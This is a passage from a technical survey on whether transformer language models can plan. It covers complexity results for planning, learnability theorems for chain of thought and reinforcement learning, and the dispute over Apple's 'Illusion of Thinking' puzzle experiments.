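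The organisers chose the task sizes by hand, so the scores don't measure the domains' relative difficulty, but they do show that worst-case complexity poorly predicts where a planner will do badly. LAMA is complete, yet it runs out of time on tasks that a short program could solve.

Competitors in this track could learn from about 99 easy tasks per domain for up to 24 hours. The winner, GOFAI, learns which parts of a task it can leave out. It scored 508.5 in total, while LAMA scored 517.6 without any learning. Muninn, from the group behind the graph neural networks described earlier, scored 226.3, but it was at a disadvantage because the organisers ran it without the graphics processors it was designed for. Specialisation did help in some domains. On Ferry, for example, the planner Vanir scored 76.3 and LAMA scored 64.0.

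### When only the plan length matters

Many practical tasks are large but have short plans. If a plan has at most *k* steps and there are *a* possible actions, a planner could try all of the roughly *a*ᵏ sequences. For ten steps and 1,000 actions, that is about 10³⁰ sequences, and doubling the number of actions multiplies the total by about a thousand. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time at most *f*(*k*) · *n*ᶜ, where *n* is the input length, *c* is a constant and *f* can be any function. Any exponential growth then depends only on *k*, so making a task larger without lengthening its plans increases the running time only polynomially.

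Bäckström, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The Complexity of Planning Revisited*, used the plan length *k* as the parameter and classified planning under several restrictions. Without restrictions, finding a plan of at most *k* steps is complete for W[2], a class whose hardest problems are widely believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable. If each action changes only one variable, the problem drops to W[1], which most researchers believe to be smaller. Both versions are PSPACE-complete under the usual analysis. Some planning software for spacecraft has the same one-variable restriction.

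Planning becomes fixed-parameter tractable if no two actions can set the same variable to the same value. The proof uses an existing planning algorithm that works backwards from the goal. Whenever a condition lacks a cause, the algorithm must either link it to an action already in the plan or add a new one. Under this restriction, at most one new action can supply the condition, and the plan never holds more than *k* + 2 items (up to *k* actions, the initial state and the goal). The number of choices at each point therefore depends on *k* and not on the size of the task.

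However, the proof's bound allows a search tree with about 10¹⁹ nodes for *k* = 3 and about 10¹⁷⁴ for *k* = 10, so it gives little indication of how fast a planner will run. Bäckström and colleagues suggest that many successful applications are "almost tractable" in this sense and that planners exploit this without being designed to. As evidence, they show that the unmodified algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable if each action has a bounded number of preconditions and only a bounded number of actions share any given effect. Many versions of the Logistics domain meet these conditions, but the Blocksworld encoding above does not. With *n* blocks, *n* − 1 actions share the effect of putting one given block on another, because the block may come from the table or from any of the remaining *n* − 2 blocks.

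### Padding a task with the length of its plan

Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) point out in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that many researchers find complexity results for planning disappointing or irrelevant, because nearly every planning language is PSPACE-complete or worse, while most benchmark domains are NP-complete or easier. To show how coarse the PSPACE-complete label is, they imagine a language in which carrying out a single action can require solving a PSPACE-complete problem. Planning in that language is still PSPACE-complete, just like planning in STRIPS.

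STRIPS reaches the same class with simple actions because its plans can be exponentially long. To separate the difficulty due to plan length from any other difficulty, Bäckström and Jonsson ask whether a task has a plan of at most ℓ actions, and write ℓ as a row of ℓ ones instead of in binary. For the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, the limit of 1,048,575 moves takes up 20 binary digits or 1,048,575 ones. Running time is measured against the length of the input, so writing the limit in ones allows a planner more time to produce a long plan. Printing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi then takes polynomial time, so the length of the answer was the only difficulty.

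With this padding, planning is NP-complete for ordinary actions, however long the plans are. If checking one step requires solving an NP-complete problem, as it does in languages with complicated timing constraints, padded planning is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Padding therefore distinguishes languages that are all PSPACE-complete under the usual measure.

They also estimate how much guessing a planner needs. Writing down a plan of ℓ steps with *a* possible actions takes ℓ · log₂ *a* bits. For the three-block problem, with three steps and 18 actions, that is about 12.5 bits. For a padded input of length *x*, guessing on the order of *x* log *x* bits is enough. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, the number of guessed bits cannot grow more slowly than *x*/log *x*. Padded planning is therefore easier than PSPACE-completeness suggests, but as far as anyone knows it is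 still exponentially hard.

As with plans of capped length, idealised transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can decide padded planning exactly if P = NP.

### People and hard puzzles

People also fail as instances grow. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes more than 12 days at one move per second, without breaks or mistakes. Problems with short answers can also be hard. Choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, known as the knapsack problem, is NP-hard, and 40 items already form about 10¹² possible sets, far too many for a person to compare one by one.

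If failing on some instances is enough to show that a system cannot plan, then people cannot plan either. This supports the reply about generality, but a sceptic can hold transformers to a stricter standard than people, who offer no guarantees.

### Failing by silence and failing by error

LAMA can return a plan, report that it has explored every reachable state without finding one, or run out of time or memory. A user who gets no answer after 30 minutes knows that the question is still open. A language model that fails may return a list of actions that looks just like a valid plan but contains an impossible step. A user who acts on that plan finds out during execution, when the earlier steps may be impossible to undo.

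A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid. If P ≠ PSPACE, no planner with a polynomial time limit can solve every task, but such a planner can still be sound, because it can decline to answer. This limit therefore explains why systems leave tasks unsolved, but not why they return wrong plans.

Sceptics can also point to completeness. LAMA will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. If it solves a task within 30 minutes, it will also solve it with a limit of an hour, and its best plan will be at least as good. A language model has no such guarantee. It may write a longer chain of thought and end up with a worse answer, for instance by abandoning a valid plan it had already found.

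Third, the hardness theorems predict failures on some large tasks, but they don't account for the failures on three-block problems mentioned earlier. The limits of all planners are therefore no defence of a model that fails on small tasks.

These are strong objections, but LAMA's guarantees apply to its algorithm, and a program that implements it can have bugs. Fišer and Pommerening note that some planners in the 2023 competition still had bugs after several rounds of tests, and one entry scored zero in two of the tracks because of a bug. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas used two separate programs to check the plans from their own domain-specific strategies.

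Soundness and completeness are also easy to achieve on their own. A program could list all action sequences in order of length, check each one and return the first that works. It would be sound and complete, and for the three-block problem it would check at most 6,175 sequences, including the empty one. With ten blocks and 900 actions, there are 810,000 sequences of two actions and 729 million of three. LAMA is useful because it combines these guarantees with estimates that help it solve many tasks quickly.

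Extra computation also helps less than the guarantee suggests. In the worst case, doubling the time limit lets a planner handle only one more proposition. The competition's speed track reflects this by awarding 1 − log *T*/log 300 points for a task solved in *T* seconds, between 1 and 300, so every doubling of the time lowers the score by 0.12 points. LAMA also stores every state it has explored, so beyond a certain point more time doesn't help without more memory.

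Finally, a language model can be combined with a separate program that checks its plans. If the checker rejects a plan, the model can try again, so the combined system is sound and the user sees only valid plans. Because softmax sampling gives every token some chance, repeated attempts will in principle eventually produce any plan that fits in the model's output, but this may take very long. Choosing each of three actions at random from the 18 available would produce the only three-step plan for the three-block problem once in 5,832 attempts on average, and the model helps only to the extent that it does better than chance. If a task has no plan, the loop would never end, whereas LAMA can finish its search and report that no plan exists.

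### Four meanings of "general"

People who argue about whether transformers are general planners often mean different things by "general". Premise 3 uses the most demanding meaning, a correct answer on every instance. LAMA meets this standard if it has no time limit. If P ≠ PSPACE, no system can meet it in polynomial time. For tasks stated as action templates, no system can do so even if P = PSPACE.

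A planner can also be general in the sense that it accepts any domain and handles tasks of modest size. The planning competition tries to measure this kind of generality, and most users want something close to it. LAMA largely qualifies because it scored points in all seven of the new domains in 2023, although its single point in Labyrinth shows gaps. A policy trained for Blocksworld does not qualify, even if it handles any number of blocks. No complexity theorem rules out a transformer that is general in this sense, because there are only finitely many tasks up to any fixed size.

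Someone who needs a reliable tool may care more about guaranteed correctness. LAMA provides it, apart from bugs, but a language model alone does not, and neither does a person. Adding a checker to a model ensures that any plan it returns is valid, but the system still cannot establish that a task has no plan. The guarantee depends on the procedure a system follows, regardless of the hardware or network that runs it, so the hand-built transformers described earlier, which imitate a Turing machine exactly, would have the same guarantees as any planner they imitated.

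The remaining meaning of "general" is that a planner improves steadily with more computation. Such a planner may fail on a short run and succeed on a longer one, and no class of solvable tasks is permanently out of its reach. LAMA has this property as long as its memory grows with time. A transformer that answers in one pass lacks it because its computation is fixed. A language model with a checker has a weak form of it, since drawing more samples cannot lower the chance of finding a valid plan.

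| System | All instances, in polynomial time | Any domain at modest size | Guaranteed correctness | Steady improvement with computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | no, if P ≠ PSPACE | largely | yes, apart from bugs | yes, if memory grows too |
| learned policy for one domain | no | no | no | no |
| language model alone | no, if P ≠ PSPACE | a question for experiments | no | no guarantee |
| language model with a plan checker | no, if P ≠ PSPACE | a question for experiments | for the plans it returns | yes, on solvable tasks |
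| person | no | for small tasks | no | no guarantee |

The complexity argument addresses only the column on all instances, where LAMA and language models have the same entry. The sceptic's case rests instead on guaranteed correctness and steady improvement. It would be just as strong if P equalled PSPACE, because a model that returns invalid plans without warning would still do so.

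## Whether training finds the algorithms a transformer could run

Researchers built the transformers in the earlier proofs by hand, but language models are trained by gradient descent. This method starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the model's errors on a batch of examples. An expressivity theorem shows that some setting of the weights solves a problem, but not that gradient descent will find it.

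Many settings of the weights can fit the same examples but give different answers on other inputs. A network that has seen only plans of up to 100 actions may have learned to check plans, or it may have learned a shortcut that works only up to that length. The examples may also provide no useful gradient for training. Suppose a network has to learn whether a hidden selection from 50 random bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are about 10¹⁵ possible selections, and every wrong one gives the right answer exactly half the time, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess.

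The possibility that training may not find these algorithms is a more serious objection than the complexity argument. Complexity theorems limit every system that has to answer in a reasonable time, but a failure of training could affect transformers in particular, on tasks that a short program solves easily. The chain-of-thought reply doesn't address this objection, because it relies on weights that researchers chose by hand. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) makes this point about Merrill and Sabharwal's result on Turing machines, which doesn't show whether training can find such weights. No general theorem shows that training must fail, either. The outcome depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so each result holds only under particular conditions.

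### Checking plans longer than those in training

Sarrof and colleagues studied an easier task than planning, in which a network reads an initial state, a plan and a goal and decides whether the plan is valid. They asked whether a network trained on short plans also judges longer ones correctly, which is called length generalization. The domain stays the same in both of their settings. In one, the objects also stay the same, while in the other, the test problems can contain more objects than any training problem.

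Expressivity is not the obstacle here. A padded transformer with suitable weights can check a plan of any length in one pass, and Sarrof and colleagues cite a proof that some transformers with hard attention can check STRIPS plans as well. Their own analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to capture what transformers can learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs. A C-RASP program can

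- test which symbol is at a position;
- count the earlier positions that have some property, or look a fixed distance back;
- add, subtract and compare counts;
- combine true-or-false results.

A C-RASP program has a fixed number of lines, however long the input is. According to a theorem from earlier work, if such a program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. In experiments, networks have tended not to generalize on tasks that no C-RASP program can solve.

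The theorem describes an idealised form of training, not gradient descent. It assumes that training selects the simplest transformer that is right on every input up to half the target length, where "simple" means few layers, small weights and no rules that depend on the exact distance between far-apart positions. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough, and each wrong one fails on some training input once the inputs are long enough. Beyond a certain length, only correct algorithms remain, but the theorem doesn't specify that length. It also assumes weights with a fixed number of bits and activation functions that real networks only approximate. It covers models that answer without chain of thought and use either absolute position codes or none, but not the rotary codes common in current language models.

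C-RASP has a fixed alphabet, so it can't handle new objects. Sarrof and colleagues therefore added an operation that tests whether two places in the text mention the same object, without identifying the object. A program can then match "at(ball, room)" in the initial state with a later "pick(ball, room, gripper)". They prove that the extended language, C\*-RASP, gives the same kind of guarantee when the number of objects and the length of the plan grow together.

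### When counting is enough

In a *delete-free* domain, actions only add propositions. A proposition is true if it was true at the start or if at least one action has added it, so a program can check whether it is true just by counting the actions that have added it.

Counting also works in *well-formed* domains, where no action adds a proposition that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Additions and deletions of the same proposition must therefore alternate. A proposition that starts false is true whenever its additions outnumber its deletions by one, and a proposition that starts true is true whenever the two numbers are equal. The Blocksworld encoding used earlier is well-formed, so a program can tell that the red block is clear before step 3 of the three-block plan by counting one addition of "clear(R)" and no deletions.

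In ordinary STRIPS domains, an action may add something that is already true. For example, a lamp may have the actions "on", "off" and "wait", none of which has a precondition. The plans "on, on, off" and "on, off, on" contain the same actions the same number of times, but only the second leaves the lamp on. To check a plan, a model must therefore determine whether "on" or "off" came last, ignoring any "wait". No C-RASP program recognises this pattern, known as flip-flop. Sarrof and colleagues built a STRIPS domain of this kind to prove that length generalization can fail.

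The other difficult case is *conditional effects*, where what an action does depends on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. Whether a light ends up on depends on the *parity* of the presses that affected it, meaning whether their number is odd or even. A C-RASP program can count the presses, but it would then have to compare the count with 1, 3, 5 and so on, and a fixed number of lines can't cover every odd number.

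The proof for conditional effects encodes a parity question as a plan. In a row of three lights, pressing the left one and then the middle one changes only the right one, because the other two switch twice. Pressing the same light twice changes nothing. If all the lights start off, a plan made up of these two kinds of pairs leaves them off exactly when it contains an even number of left-middle pairs.

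Flip-flop and parity are both inside TC0, so the complexity bound on a single pass doesn't explain these failures. C-RASP sets a narrower limit, which can depend on how the domain is written. Lights Out becomes well-formed if each press has a separate action for every combination of affected lights. A corner light then needs 8 actions, and the standard five-by-five board needs 512. Sarrof and colleagues also checked the ten domains of the 2023 competition's learning track and found that seven are well-formed, including Ferry. Satellite is not, because a satellite may take the same image twice.

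### What the networks learned

To test these predictions, they trained eight-layer networks with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions and the test plans up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. The plans came from Lights Out and two other domains. In Colors, actions put colours into bags or take them out. In Heavy Grippers, a robot carries balls between rooms and must move to recharge before it can lift a heavy one.

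| Domain and variant | Prediction | Accuracy with more objects (plans of 100 actions) | Accuracy with longer plans (about 180 to 200 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, well-formed | generalizes | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Colors, ordinary STRIPS | fails | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Heavy Grippers, well-formed | generalizes | 100% | 98.1% |
| Heavy Grippers, delete-free | generalizes | 96.2% | 90.1% |

The "more objects" column shows the largest problems tested, with 15 objects in Colors and 121 to 140 in Heavy Grippers. Both variants of Colors scored nearly 100% at the lengths seen in training, so the STRIPS network had learned something that worked on short plans but not on long ones. In the delete-free case, accuracy fell to about 90%, although the theory predicts success on that task. The theorem applies only beyond some unknown length, so it doesn't guarantee a perfect score at any particular length.

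On Lights Out with conditional effects, the networks stayed at chance even on plans of the lengths they had trained on, although the theory only rules out a solution that carries over to longer plans. The networks were nearly perfect at all lengths on the well-formed version of the puzzle.

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, even in well-formed domains. The Turing machine tasks behind premise 1 become well-formed if each action omits effects that change nothing, such as writing a blank over a blank. Deciding whether a plan exists is therefore PSPACE-complete even for tasks whose plans a transformer can learn to check. Sarrof and colleagues say that extending their findings to plan generation is not trivial. The proofs of their negative results rely on plans that contain loops, and the best plans may be much shorter.

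### Learning to search a graph

Finding a plan means finding a path through a network of states, so some researchers train transformers to find paths in small networks, or graphs, given in full in the input. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the input lists the one-way links of a graph without loops, along with a start and a goal, and the model has to name the next point on a path to the goal. The paper measures difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps the model has to search ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

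The researchers trained one small network on random graphs and another on a balanced set, in which every lookahead was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. Each was trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of at most 41 points. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and the network trained on them did badly at larger lookaheads, even at five, which occurred in its training data. The network trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on all types of test graph. A third, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but no larger ones.

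They then altered individual attention weights to see which ones mattered for the answer, and reconstructed the algorithm from the results. For every point in the graph, the network keeps a set of points known to be reachable from it, and each layer extends these sets by merging them. This is essentially the doubling method described earlier for transformers that repeat a block of layers. Here gradient descent found it unaided, given the right data.

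However, learning became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the network write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up, made the task easier to learn and required only a constant number of layers, but the networks still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers concluded that future transformers will not learn to search with standard training. That is a large extrapolation from small networks trained from scratch. But their graphs were also tiny by planning standards. Forty-one points can represent the 13 arrangements of three blocks but not the 73 arrangements of four, and a planner usually has to work out the graph from the actions instead of reading it from a list.

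Harder training data can make a transformer less likely to learn the correct algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can tell whether two points in a graph are connected if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the model towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. The proof that the model learns the algorithm requires most of the training graphs to be within the limit. In their experiments, leaving out the graphs beyond the limit was enough for standard transformers to learn the exact algorithm too.

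What a transformer learns also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains. The likely reason is that a grid fits into a few dimensions, so the network can use the coordinates of two points to judge whether a path connects them, whereas separate chains have no such simple layout.

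### Training on written steps

The hidden-selection (parity) problem from the start of this section is a standard test of whether written steps help learning. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers believe that learning parity directly takes exponentially many examples or training steps, but a network can learn it efficiently with a detailed chain of thought. If the chain records the running result after every bit, a wrong step shows up immediately.

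Several theorems, each under its own assumptions, address how written intermediate steps affect learning. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers learning the parity of all the input bits with regularization, a penalty that favours simpler solutions. Its bound on the final error is much better with intermediate steps than without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) considers the parity of a hidden selection of uniformly random bits, using a one-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention. The network first learns from written steps, and training then removes them until the network gives the answer in a single pass. This can't work for every task, though. For the five-cup puzzle with lists of any length, it would require TC0 to equal NC1.

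In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the cup puzzle itself when the training data include written steps. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a task outside TC0, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. A problem is a list of clauses such as *x*₁ = *g*₁(*x*₀) and *x*₂ = *g*₂(*x*₁), in which each action *g* turns one variable's value into the next variable's value. The network starts from the value of *x*₀ and writes the other values one by one, each time finding the right clause and applying its action.

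How far the skill extends depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as when turning a dial, training on chains of one and two steps is enough for chains of up to about *d*ᶜ steps, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and *c* is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. With *d* = 10,000 and *c* = ½, that would be on the order of 100 steps. If the actions are all the possible rearrangements, as with the cups, the network can handle only chains a constant factor longer than those in training.

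Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to distracting clauses. With five cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a ball from one given place to another, so the network can often get the right value by looking at the wrong clause. It therefore learns to focus less sharply, and a longer list dilutes its attention further. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a dial with six positions one action in six would also give the right value by accident, nearly the same share. Their proof also shows that the feed-forward step comes to rely more on the action than on the current value with rearrangements, but relies on both equally with the dial.

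Self-training removes the limit. In each round, the network writes out solutions to longer problems, trains on them, and can then solve problems twice as long. Nine rounds take it from 2 steps to 1,024. The number of variable names sets the maximum length, because each name appears as a new variable only once in a problem.

The assumptions behind these theorems are strong:

- The network has one attention layer without position codes, followed by a feed-forward step. Its embeddings are as wide as the vocabulary, so the network has to grow with the longest problem.
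- Training uses exact average gradients and caps the network's outputs. It first teaches the feed-forward step single actions, and then adjusts only the attention weights.
- Of the 25 blocks of attention weights, training can change only the two that match variable names with each other. All the others stay at zero.
- The results hold as the vocabulary grows without limit, with far fewer actions than variables.

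The researchers thus gave the network much of the solution's structure in advance. Their experiments do show the predicted contrast between a six-position dial and rearrangements of five objects, and the gains from self-training.

### Training on outcomes alone

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 have learned to write long chains of thought from rewards for correct final answers, without examples of the right steps. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn parity either this way or from examples of the right steps, provided that the training signal is clearly stronger for the relevant bits than for the others. The network learns the relevant bits one at a time from examples of the steps, but can learn them all at once with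 reinforcement learning.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied when rewards for answers alone can teach step-by-step work. The input lists the links of two separate chains of *n* points each, in any order, and then names a starting point. The model writes points until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward only if that chain contains the starting point. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can always solve this in one step. A one-layer transformer can solve it by following the links one at a time, but it can also earn a high reward very inefficiently, by wandering back and forth on the right chain until it reaches the end.

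Whether training succeeds depends on having easy examples, which start close to the end of a chain. If a fixed share *c* of the training examples start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to take each step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, in training time proportional to *n*²/(*c*ε²). It then does so from any starting point, including ones it never saw in training. If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged for a training time exponential in *n*.

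A reward at the end of a long attempt gives very little information about any single step. Suppose an untrained model following one of two chains jumps to the other with probability 10% at each step. Over two steps, it stays on its chain 81% of the time, so a tendency to move forward raises its chance of reward. Over 50 steps, it stays only 0.5% of the time. After a jump, it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so it gets the reward about half the time whatever it does.

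These theorems apply to a single layer of linear attention in which training adjusts only the attention weights, using exact average gradients in continuous time. The initial weights treat all points alike. The model can write only points, and never the same one twice in a row. Before training, it must already favor forward over backward steps by a fixed margin and have at least a fixed chance of switching chains. The positive theorem also excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, though Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect this condition is unnecessary. In their smaller experiments, the main results held without most of these assumptions.

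Both the chains and the variable puzzles of Huang and colleagues have exactly one correct next step at each point. The Turing machine tasks do too, but most planning domains offer a choice of actions. The closest evidence on tasks with choices comes from the graph search experiment, where writing out steps didn't overcome the difficulty with larger graphs.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on puzzles made of linked equations, with rewards based on the final answer and its format. After training only on puzzles of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new puzzles at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which included no puzzles as hard as those in the test. Training only on very easy puzzles also failed.

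Such mixtures are easy to produce for many planning domains. When actions can be undone, a program can start at the goal, take a few random actions and use the result as the initial state of an easy task. Sarrof and colleagues generated their Lights Out puzzles this way. The number of random actions roughly controls the difficulty.

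## What tests of current models show

Tests of deployed models can show whether complexity theorems explain the failures people observe, though they can't settle the theorems themselves, which cover inputs of every length. If models fail because they can't do enough serial computation, writing out intermediate steps should help them most on tasks with long chains of dependent steps. Tasks from harder complexity classes should cause more trouble than tasks that are merely long, and extra computation should let a model solve larger tasks.

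### Where written steps help

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared short answers with written-out reasoning in three language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the short condition, the models had at most 32 tokens for most answers, 64 for competition mathematics and 256 for code. In the other, they could write up to 2,048. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored as follows:

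| Benchmark | Content | Short answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems in arithmetic | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 62.2% | 85.4% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | multiple-choice science questions | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Across the three models, written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks and by at most 4.6 on the multiple-choice ones. Within GSM8K, they helped more on longer problems. The largest model's short-answer accuracy fell from 54% on one-step problems to 7% on problems with seven or more steps, although only 14 problems were that long. With written steps, its accuracy stayed above 91% at every problem length. The gap remained when Kurtulush replaced the names and numbers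 in the problems, so memorised answers don't explain it.

These results support the idea behind the chain-of-thought reply, but they don't test the theorems. Kurtulush labels the mathematics benchmarks P-complete, yet GSM8K problems take two to eight arithmetic steps, and a constant-depth circuit can carry out any fixed number of such steps. Kurtulush took the study's hypotheses from Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem about composing functions, but calculates that for these models the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts longer than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. Models with more room to write also had more computation, so the study can't separate the two effects. Kurtulush predicted that written steps would hurt performance on the multiple-choice questions, but they did not.

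None of these benchmarks involves planning, but *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that does. It has 1,040 questions of eight kinds, including which actions are applicable in a state, what state an action leads to, whether a state is reachable, and which propositions are landmarks. The models came from three families and had up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers analysed the answers with a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's abilities and each question's difficulty.

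Two separate abilities explained the models' answers better than one, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The first, which covers applicable actions, state changes and plan checking, improved with larger models and written steps. The second, which covers reachability and landmarks, hardly changed. The evidence for a second ability is modest, since including it raised the share of held-out answers predicted correctly only from 84.7% to 86.1%.

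A shortage of serial computation would produce nearly the opposite pattern. A single pass with suitable weights can work out the effect of one action, whereas reachability can require a long search, so written steps should matter most there. A likely explanation is that the models did not write out a search. However, the researchers also tested a setup in which the models kept files of states to explore, states visited and dead ends. Eight models could use this setup properly, and seven of them were no more accurate overall than with ordinary chain of thought.

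### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most disputed test of length against difficulty came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose size *N* they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line change sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over one another, and never move backwards. It takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
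- River Crossing, in which *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which *N* blocks in two stacks have to form a single stack in a new order.

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts on puzzles, pairing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

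On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time and never solved the nine-disk one. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, and one model made its first illegal move as early as move four.

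The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size but fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most answers were far below the token limit. When the prompt contained a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer. Length did not predict accuracy well across puzzles, since models that solved Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves failed River Crossing puzzles of 11. The number of possible arrangements doesn't explain this either. River Crossing with six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, has at most 128 arrangements, while Hanoi with eight disks on three pegs has 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing examples in training.

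Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one is easy to choose. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk moves to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, whose direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A solver that follows this rule never has to search, so the puzzle tests whether a model can repeat a simple step many times without error. The PSPACE-completeness of planning has no bearing on failures to do this.

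### The objections and the answers

Lawsen (2025) replied on 10 June 2025 with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen acknowledges Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen's main objection was about output length. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits in 64,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 does not. Some models also cut their answers short, writing that they did so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that the trials were too few for firm statistics. The program is also a textbook example that the models had probably seen.

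Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the test counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen further objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than one that is merely valid.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that small errors accumulate. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right has a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves of the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi. They also objected to the ban on tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly answered that some solvable River Crossing puzzles were "logically impossible". When it could write and run Python code, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o with the same tools solved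 puzzles of up to five pairs but failed at 20 because it did not detect that its strategy was wrong.

Apple's researchers responded in a revised version of their paper in November 2025. They removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and the Blocks World prompt printed there no longer asks for the minimum number of moves. They kept their conclusions because the models' performance collapses on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth of 255, and all 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the token limit. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse comes before the token limit and suggested that models stop too early. But the failures at eight disks typically involved wrong moves rather than early stops, so output length doesn't explain them. The unsolvable River Crossing puzzles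 don't explain the failures with three pairs either.

The point about accumulated errors is harder to dismiss. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most likely token, and it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes. One wrong move in about 150 would give a success rate of 43% at seven disks, 18% at eight and 3% at nine. That drop looks sudden only because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

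A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. Nor does a constant error rate explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. No theorem about transformers predicts that decline, which more plausibly reflects what the models learned in training about when to stop.

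The two sides disagree about tool use because they disagree about what the test is for. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted to know whether a model can carry out many steps by itself, which the test couldn't show if a program did the steps. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether the system, including its tools, can solve the puzzle. The complexity argument is about the transformer, so Apple's test is the relevant one for it, while someone who needs a plan would care more about whether the whole system can solve the puzzle.

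### A million moves without an error

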